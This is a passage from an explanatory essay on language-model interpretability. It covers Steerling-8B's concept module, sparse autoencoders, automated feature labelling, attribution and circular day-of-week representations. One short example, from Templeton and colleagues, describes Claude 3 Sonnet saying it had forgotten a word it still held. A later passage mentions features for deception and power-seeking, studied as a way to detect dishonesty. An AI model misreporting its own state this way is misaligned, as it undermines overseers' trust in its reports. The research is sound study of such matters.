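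Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curve to an artefact of the fixed vocabulary size, not to concept models gaining more from scale. The vocabulary is the same size in every model, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B. Small concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the curve steeper.

The experiments show no sign that the performance penalty from using concepts grows with scale. Its size at eight billion parameters is less clear, because Madsen and colleagues report no model of that size trained on the same data without concepts. They describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets they list for concept models differ by a factor of only about 30, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these. Extrapolating the best curve still predicted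 Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72.

They fitted similar curves to four measures of interpretability. One set of curves used only the amount of computation, and the other used model size and number of training tokens separately. The table compares their predictions with the mid-trained Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and tokens | Actual |
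|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of k and u (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of output from k and u together | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match of vectors to labels, 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with computation in both kinds of model, but the trend was loose. Computation alone accounted for 49% to 75% of the variation between models (R² of 0.49 to 0.75). Fitting size and tokens separately raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94, because the measures respond differently to the two. Larger models detected concepts better and separated k from u better, while more training text mainly improved the match between vectors and labels. No single way of dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text is therefore best for all four measures.

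The predicted overlap depends heavily on which curve is used. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling-8B did better than the curve based on computation predicted, but it did much worse than the other curve predicted. The other curve fitted the small diffusion models better, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.75.

The concept loss is also less informative than it looks. It's an average over 33,732 concepts, and the annotator assigned only about eight of them to each held-out chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability, equal to the average frequency, would also have a loss of about 0.002. The 96.2% AUC that Guide Labs reports for concept detection is better evidence, because it means that a text with a given concept nearly always gets a higher activation than one without it. In their post on the early design, Ismail and colleagues found that detection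 stayed flat across model sizes, so it's uncertain whether it improves with scale.

### Performance against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared the mid-trained model with six open models of similar size. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
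|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B's average is about 10% below the mean of the six. The gap is wider for the versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, while the five models it was compared with averaged 45.4. Only LLaMA2 scored lower than Steerling-8B.

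The concepts may not have caused the gap. Madsen and colleagues found that they had masked too much of the text late in the main training run, and the MMLU score fell about a quarter from its peak. The corpus also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training fixed much of this, raising MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 and GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4.

All the models in the table are far behind the current frontier. Leading models have long solved nearly all of GSM8K. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the same concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. This estimate only concerns size, and nobody has tested how the module would affect such a model's abilities.

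### Why the parts always add up

The split of each score is exact, as Madsen and colleagues say, because e is defined as the remainder, and it would be exact whatever the labels meant.

In the earlier story about a transfer fee, h = (1, 3) on the sport and money axes, and "club" has a score of 5. Suppose a model has one named concept, "sport", and one unnamed concept. In the first row below, the vector for "sport" lies along the sport axis. In the second row, someone has attached the label to the money axis by mistake.

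| Vector labelled "sport" | k | u | e | Contributions to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the sport axis | (0.9, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.1, 1) | 1.8 + 2 + 1.2 = 5 |
| Along the money axis | (0, 0.9) | (0, 2) | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 + 2 + 2.1 = 5 |

The residual absorbs the mistake and the total is still right. It would also be right if the label were "gardening".

In an appendix, Madsen and colleagues state that the vector reaching the output layer is identical to h. Removing the concept module from the finished model would therefore not change its outputs in normal use. Barbiero (2026) diagrammed the architecture's tensor operations in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* and likewise concluded that Steerling is a residual model.

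The same algebra affects interventions, such as raising the activation of "sport". If the software then recomputes e, the residual shrinks by exactly the amount that k grew, and the score doesn't change. The intervention works only if e stays fixed, in which case the score changes by exactly the calculated amount. Nobody has to estimate what the variable contributes at this step, which is an advantage over an explanation added from outside, but the calculation would be just as exact if the variable had the wrong name.

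The early design of Ismail and colleagues was stricter, because only k + u reached the output layer. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The version without e had a higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, it got about 31% right, compared with 36% for the version with e. Madsen and colleagues judged this drop in performance too large and kept the residual.

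Guide Labs reports that removing e from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the other result, because the finished model learned its abilities with e available and was also trained with parts of it missing, whereas the smaller model was trained entirely without it. Neither test measures how much the named concepts contribute, because both leave u in place.

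### How much of the output comes from named concepts

The main evidence that the concept module matters is a measure called concept contribution:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |e·W_y|)

Madsen and colleagues average this measure over predictions on held-out text. The average was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction training. The numerator includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. In the correctly labelled toy example, the measure is 76%, and "sport" supplies 36%.

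Madsen and colleagues give no figure for the named concepts alone, in the main text or appendices. The named concepts could supply nearly all of the 0.876 score or very little of it. Anyone with the released weights could calculate their share, which would be the most useful number for judging the model's transparency.

The reconstruction loss makes the combined figure even harder to interpret, because it trains u to account for whatever the correct labels don't. A perfect u would reduce e to zero and bring the measure to 1, however little k contributed. An experiment on the smaller model shows this dependence on u. When Madsen and colleagues compressed the vectors of the unnamed concepts to save memory, the measure fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, even though the named concepts and the match between vectors and labels didn't change.

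Absolute values can also inflate the measure. If k adds 10 points to a score, u subtracts 6 and e adds 1, concept contribution is 16/17, or 94%, even though k and u mostly cancel each other.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Steerling-8B on medical cases and concluded that the named concepts contribute very little. It found that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But the remaining 0.08% is about 27 of the 33,732 concepts, close to the 32 that the model is designed to use at each position. The figure is therefore expected from the design, and it doesn't show how much those few concepts add to the output.

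### Testing the names

Mistral-Small could have given plausible names to clusters that mean nothing to a person. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues ran a study with human annotators. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that concept, as measured by the ratio P(word | concept) / P(word).

Nine people first looked at such lists for 100 concepts, without seeing the labels. They wrote a name for each list and rated how clearly its words formed one concept. The average rating was 3.52 out of 5. The annotator found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and the words seemed incoherent in 17%.

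Eight people then rated how well several possible names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's labels averaged 3.98 and the names written by other annotators 3.50. Labels of other concepts scored 2.72 if the concepts had similar embeddings and 2.08 if they had similar places in a subject classification, so the raters weren't simply approving anything plausible.

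The result supports the naming method, though the comparison with people favours it a little. Mistral-Small wrote its labels using 50 to 100 tags per cluster, while the human annotators had only a list of words and, in some cases, no expertise in the subject. The 34 concepts are also about 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't validate each concept individually.

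The larger limitation is that the study did not use Steerling-8B. The word lists come from the annotated corpus, and Atlas's labels predate the model. The raters could tell that "academic publishers" was a good name for a set of words, but not whether the model's variable with that name had anything to do with publishing.

A label in the model has to be right about both which texts raise the concept's activation and what the concept's vector does to the output. The 96.2% detection figure measures how well the activation matches the annotator's labels. To check the vector, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens whose scores it raises most and had Mistral-Small rate how well they represented the label. A rating of 3 means some relevant tokens with significant off-topic ones, and 4 means mostly relevant tokens with minor noise. The average over a random sample of concepts was 3.73 after the main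 training run, 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction training.

So the typical vector fits its label fairly well but not cleanly. An average doesn't show how many labels are badly wrong, which matters to someone who wants to rely on a particular one. The ratings came from the same model that named the concepts, so a person might not agree with them.

### Overlap between the named and unnamed parts

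Even if the vector for "sport" is right, setting its activation to zero would leave much of the topic in place if u also contains information about sport. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with the unlabelled layer in their text generator, and had to train that layer not to reveal the concept.

In Steerling-8B, the independence loss is supposed to prevent such overlap. It stayed low for the first two thirds of the main training run, then rose sharply, peaking at around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two simultaneous changes. By then, training was masking most of the text, and the output layer was receiving more predicted concepts and fewer correct ones. Concept contribution rose at the same time, so anyone tracking only that measure would have thought the model was becoming more transparent.

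The overlap score was 1.91 at the end of the run. For mid-training, Madsen and colleagues masked less text and added a penalty on correlation between k and e, and the score fell to 1.55. Instruction training then raised it to 2.86, above the earlier peak, so the version people would talk to has the worst separation reported for any of the three finished stages. They don't know why the score rose, but suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in a dialogue, where a question and its answer can differ more than neighbouring passages of a document.

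These scores have no natural unit and measure only linear correlation. Madsen and colleagues consider a linear measure sufficient because the output layer is linear. It is sufficient for keeping the terms of a sum separate on average, but u could still contain information about a named concept in a form the scores miss.

### Steering against prompting

If the named vectors work as intended, adding one to the model's representations should bring its concept into the text. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's vector at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. They scaled the vectors so the largest effect on any token's score was the same for every concept. Mistral-Small then rated 128-token continuations from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and, separately, for writing quality. For comparison, they also put the concept's label and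 description in the prompt.

The table gives averages over 72 random concepts. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low.

| Stage and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After the main run, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
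| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced much worse writing and had a lower combined score. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's own activation stayed near zero however strongly Madsen and colleagues steered. This can happen because the network that computes the activations is separate from the vectors, so adding a concept's vector doesn't necessarily raise its activation.

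They concluded that the model had never learned to respond to an added vector, so they added four short practice phases to mid-training. In these phases, one loss rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and another rewarded it for assigning higher probability to words typical of that concept. Both steering scores improved.

The practice accounts for only part of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, mid-training without it raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.21, and adding it raised the score further to 1.24. The practice improved quality more, from 0.99 to 1.14.

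Steering the model after mid-training scored 1.148, slightly below the 1.156 for prompting it before mid-training. Madsen and colleagues did not report a score for prompting after mid-training, but it probably improved too, since mid-training improved the model on every benchmark they used. So there's no evidence that steering by named concepts works better than asking for them in a prompt.

Removing a concept also caused problems. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the scores of publishing words, as intended, but it raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because the vector had been lowering them. Madsen and colleagues fixed this by applying the subtraction only to tokens whose scores the vector raises. The fix is sensible, but it was needed because the vector had effects that its label doesn't describe.

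Basu and colleagues tried to use the named concepts to correct Steerling-8B's mistakes. They gave the model 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and it flagged 51 of the hazards. In the cases written by physicians, they then changed the activations of 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard. Oddly, the best setting was to turn these concepts off. This corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

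This is a poor result for anyone hoping to repair the model by hand, but it's weak evidence about the labels. Steerling-8B could barely do the task, since it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Basu and colleagues also chose the concepts by comparing activations in caught and missed cases, not by reading their names. They describe the whole library as medical, although only 8% of it is, and they don't report whether it contains suitable concepts for the hazards they tested.

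## The case for finding directions first and naming them afterwards

Steerling-8B still needs three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Researchers who favour discovery expect any list of concepts written in advance to be similarly incomplete. They would train an ordinary model without specifying its directions, find the directions it learned, and leave only the naming to people or other models.

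### What a list written in advance can miss

In the Othello experiment, anyone listing concepts in advance would have chosen black and white pieces, not the current player's and the opponent's. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) cites this case and points out that searching for directions without labels would have avoided the assumption that colour mattered.

Templeton and colleagues also give an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked to forget a word, the model replied that it had. A direction they had labelled "internal conflict" was active, and strengthening it made the model reveal the word and explain that it can't forget information. Someone listing concepts for detecting dishonesty would probably have included "deception" but might not have thought of internal conflict.

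A list can also contain concepts that the model can't detect, as Rao, Mahajan and colleagues point out in *Discover-then-Name* (2024).

Anthropic's researchers first tried to build models whose neurons would be easy to name. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they forced networks to use very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one, which rules out superposition. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. The researchers explain this with an example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common properties, A to D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss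 is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours a neuron that responds to two properties.

This is a good reason not to expect sparsity alone to produce clean neurons. But it has little bearing on the models in the previous two sections, which had a separate loss that rewarded them for matching the labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the representations of a finished model. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, usually many more than the representation has entries, and it tries to rebuild each representation h from a few of them:

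ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

The vector b is a fixed offset. Each activation fᵢ comes from a weighted sum of the entries of h, followed by a ReLU, so it is never negative. A direction together with its activation is called a feature. Training adjusts the weights and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where every direction has length one. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the activations times a number λ that the researcher picks.

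The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can build the same vector in many ways. Suppose a text has the representation (3, 4) on the sport and money axes, and the dictionary contains sport (1, 0), money (0, 1) and a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), that fits stories about transfer fees. With b = 0 and λ = 1, three possible answers are:

| Sport | Money | Transfer fees | Error | Penalty | Total |
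|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The first two answers rebuild the text perfectly, and the one that uses a single feature has the lower penalty. The third answer scores better than both, even though it gets the strength of the feature wrong. This error is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harmed their autoencoders.

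Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Their autoencoder keeps the k largest activations, sets the others to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. In the example, the dot products of (3, 4) with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps the 5 and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. This top-k rule also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

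This procedure uses no labels, and the autoencoder's training does not use information about how each direction affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues count the second point as an advantage because they can name a feature from the texts that activate it, then use its effect on the output as an independent check on the name.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues started with a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argue that its typical feature is interpretable. They take no position on whether the model is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

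In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method also works in a much larger model by applying it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. For 82% of a sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not simply rediscovering neurons.

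The best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

A feature for errors in code is more informative because Templeton and colleagues looked for cases that would show their label was wrong. The feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't detecting typos in general. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so "typos in code" would have been too narrow a label. When they turned the feature up, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero, the model responded to code with a real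 bug by giving the output the code would have produced without the bug.

Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. Holding it at five times its maximum made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and describe the function as returning a sum.

These results are impressive because Templeton and colleagues chose the names by looking at inputs, and nobody had trained Claude to respond to the features, whereas Steerling-8B was trained to respond to its concept vectors. However, most of the demonstrations set features to values several times higher than any the model produces by itself. They show that a direction can push the output towards its label, but not that the model uses the direction that way on ordinary text.

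Other groups have since built on this work. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4, and researchers have released collections of autoencoders for open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used top-k autoencoders to study how language models reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used autoencoder features to match symbols from independently built systems, and found that the features help once rare ones are given more weight.

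### Having a language model write the labels

Nobody can read the example texts for 34 million features. Automated labelling, in which a language model writes the descriptions, began with neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described how GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and GPT-4's labels were worse than people's.

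In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to sparse autoencoders. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. Llama generated a short description, such as "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence".

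The choice of excerpts affects the label, and on average, excerpts from the whole range of activations gave better labels than the strongest examples alone. Given the strongest examples of one feature, the model labelled it as the concept of a buffer. The wider sample led to a broader label that included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this label better predicted where the feature would be active. For another feature, the strongest examples were clearly about food, but the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that was barely better than guessing.

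The next step is to score the label, and there are several ways to do this:

- In simulation, the original method, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.
- In detection, the model reads the label and some excerpts, and picks out the excerpts that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the excerpts have marked tokens, and the model judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

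Paulo and colleagues prefer detection and fuzzing because a feature is inactive on almost all text, so a useful label should help someone tell active cases from inactive ones. These tests are also much cheaper than simulation. The researchers estimate that detection costs about $590 for 100,000 features with Llama, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. Writing labels for a million features would cost only about $200, so most of the expense is in checking them.

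Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. One feature's label, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identifies the right kind of word, usually "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection because "is" appears in many sentences and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature.

With equal numbers of activating and other excerpts, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. So the labels are informative, but a typical one leads to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. People's ratings of the labels correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.59. The scores also depend on how researchers set up the test, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variation to such choices.

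Some features are easier to name by what they do than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features, they had a language model describe the effect of strengthening the feature, then measured how much the text generated with the feature strengthened raised the probability another model gave that description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a label is sometimes poor only because the labeller looked at what activates the feature rather than at what it does.

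### Tracing an output through its features

To explain a particular output, researchers also need to know which features it depended on. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and investigated why the model preferred "sad" to "happy" as the next word.

They could have turned off each active feature in turn and measured the change, but this requires a separate run of the model every time. A faster estimate, called attribution, uses the gradient g, which measures how quickly the score of "sad" minus the score of "happy" changes as each entry of h changes:

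attribution of feature i = fᵢ × (dᵢ·g)

If a feature has activation 4 and dᵢ·g is 0.5, its attribution is 2, so turning the feature off should reduce the lead of "sad" by about 2. This estimate would be exact at the last layer, like the contributions in Steerling-8B. It's approximate for features in the middle of a model because the later layers are not linear. In these case studies, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects.

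The two most important features were one for wanting to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and one for sadness, active on "John feels". The most active features included ones for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Attribution therefore revealed an apparent intermediate step between what John said and the predicted word, which a list of the most active features would have missed.

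This analysis covers only one layer and doesn't show that the first feature caused the second. Attribution graphs are meant to fill this gap. Each node is a feature at a particular position in the text, and each link is an estimate of how much one feature contributes to a later one or to the output. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) analysed and labelled paths of this kind by hand, while Marks and colleagues (2025) found ways to discover them automatically, including a path involved in gender bias. Feldhus and Kopf add that nobody can yet automatically describe an arbitrary graph in words, so people still have to interpret the whole graph even when a language model has named every feature in it.

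### Classifiers that discover their concepts

Rao and colleagues used discovered features to build a concept bottleneck model for images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of a large set of captioned photographs, without using the captions. To name a feature, they compared its direction with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and chose the closest word. They then fitted a linear classifier with few large weights to the feature activations. They used the same features for all four test datasets.

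The table gives the percentage of images that each method classified correctly, using the same version of CLIP.

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP, no concepts | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| Discover-then-name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| *Language in a Bottle* | 78.9 | not given | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |

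The discovered concepts reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point and outperformed concepts that a language model had written for each dataset. With a smaller version of CLIP, however, *Language in a Bottle* did slightly better on the two CIFAR datasets.

The names are less reliable than the accuracy. In a user study, features whose directions were far from any word often had no consistent meaning. The vocabulary also limits what a name can express. Two features, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, were both named "bridges". When Rao and colleagues removed that word from the vocabulary, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of those kinds. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary fixed both names.

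The names were still good enough to help correct a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. On test images that broke this pattern, it was right for 71% of land birds and 58% of water birds. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised these figures to 87% and 71%, while accuracy on images that fit the pattern fell by less than two percentage points.

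### Tying features to a chosen list

Discovery is inconvenient for someone who already knows which concepts matter, because a concept may be spread over many features. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) combine discovery with concepts chosen in advance. They first train a sparse autoencoder in the usual way, then continue training with one feature, or slot, reserved for each concept on a list and the other features left free.

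The second phase adds three losses. The first rewards the autoencoder when the correct slot is the most active. The second penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, much like Steerling-8B's independence loss. The third trains a small network to predict the answer to a question from the slots alone.

They tested this on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each question was about one of six facts, such as a person's birth date or university. In a middle layer, the correct slot was the most active for every test question and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. An ordinary autoencoder spread each fact over hundreds or thousands of features.

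Yang and colleagues then tried to swap one fact for another by asking about the first and strengthening the slot for the second. When they asked for a person's birth date and strengthened the "university" slot, the model answered "Wesleyan University". They give a success rate of 94.8% in their abstract but 84.7% in their results, and the lower figure fits their count of 154 failures in 1,000 attempts. The slot has to be strengthened by the right amount, since using five times that amount reduced the success rate to 23%. Without the penalty on correlation, the correct slot was still the most active for 69% of the unfamiliar questions, but swaps succeeded less than 5% of the time. As in the text generator of Sun and colleagues, control depended on keeping the concepts out of the unlabelled part.

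Yang and colleagues concede that the one-to-one match comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the facts. The original objection to fixed lists also applies to the slots, though the free features can pick up what the list leaves out. Their main tests used at most 20 concepts. *TaxoSAE* (2026) extends the idea by arranging slots in levels, so that a slot for a specific concept, such as "dog", should be active only if the slot for its category, "animal", is too.

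### What supporters concede

Sparse autoencoders don't rebuild representations exactly. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's middle layer unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's representations with their autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The 10% figure is a better guide to how much is missing than an older measure, on which the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. The older measure compares the damage with that from setting the whole representation to zero, which ruins the model.

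Supporters reply that the errors shrink fairly predictably as autoencoders grow. However, Gao and colleagues found that their curves fit better when they included some error that never goes away. They suggest that representations may contain noise or other kinds of structure, and other kinds of structure would be a problem for the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. A more convincing reply is that many uses don't require a full reconstruction. The experiment with the code-error feature works even if the rest of the dictionary is incomplete, although an audit of everything the model represents would need a complete one.

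The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Roughly 65% of that dictionary's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept was likely to have its own feature only if it was common enough in the training text. The researchers estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. They also estimate that finding every feature would take much more computation than training Claude did, though they hope for more efficient algorithms.

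They also point out that a dictionary can capture a narrow concept without a dedicated feature, because several broad features can specify it together. This is true, but it makes the concept harder to label, since there is no single direction to name. Larger dictionaries create the opposite difficulty by splitting one concept into several features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven, and the method doesn't determine which version is right.

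Perhaps the most serious concession is that nobody knows what a sparse autoencoder should optimise. Low error and few active features are only substitutes for interpretability. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could give every representation its own direction, which would be perfectly accurate with only one active feature at a time but would explain nothing. Supporters therefore rely on other evidence, such as labelling scores and the effects of interventions. Critics add that separate training runs can find different features and that simple linear probes sometimes do better on practical tasks.

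Templeton and colleagues are also cautious about drawing safety conclusions from labels. They found features for deception, power-seeking and producing biological weapons, but they expected this in a model trained on so much human writing. A feature for lying may be active because the model is lying or because it is processing a story about a liar. They suggest studying when such features become active, which requires more than knowing their labels.

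## The case against explaining a model by a list of named directions

Supporters of discovery see the ambiguity of a feature for lying as a reason to study features more closely. Others suspect that a list of named directions is the wrong kind of explanation. They argue that some of what a model represents doesn't lie along single directions, that a list leaves out how the model combines concepts, that people have no words for some of those concepts, and that ordinary sentences can describe a representation better than a fixed set of labels. Few researchers hold all of these views, and several who supply the evidence for them have built sparse autoencoders.

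### Days of the week on a circle

The finding that some language models place the days of the week on a circle comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. An idealised version, with Monday at angle zero and each day a seventh of a turn after the last, has these coordinates:

| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
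| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither column has a natural name. The horizontal one could be called "closeness to Monday", but it has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, and the vertical one peaks between Tuesday and Wednesday. Together they identify the day, and moving two days later is always a turn of about 103 degrees.

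Any plane has two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is more than two separate features put together. They call a feature reducible if shifting and rotating the axes can split it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. Features that can't be split in either way are irreducible. Real data rarely fit either condition exactly, so the team measures how close each feature comes.

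Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity, because an autoencoder that has to cover a circle with few active features will probably learn many similar directions around it. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

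Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it. In Llama and Mistral, they moved the representation from one day's point on the circle to another's and replaced the rest of the representation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points all over the plane in Mistral, the angle largely determined the answer.

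They also found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation a little towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and disagreed. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day along a separate direction.

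Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce representations between days either. The representation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that they studied only this circle, and that a concept with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently.

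This makes the circle less of a problem for labelling than it first seemed. If nothing meaningful lies between the days, seven labels describe the contents of the plane fairly well. They leave out the order of the days, which matters if the model calculates by turning the circle, but whether it does is now also in doubt. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and others in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle for the calculation. If some features are irreducible, the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is still wrong, but someone building a labelled basis could label a few planes as well as many directions.

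### Dog bites man

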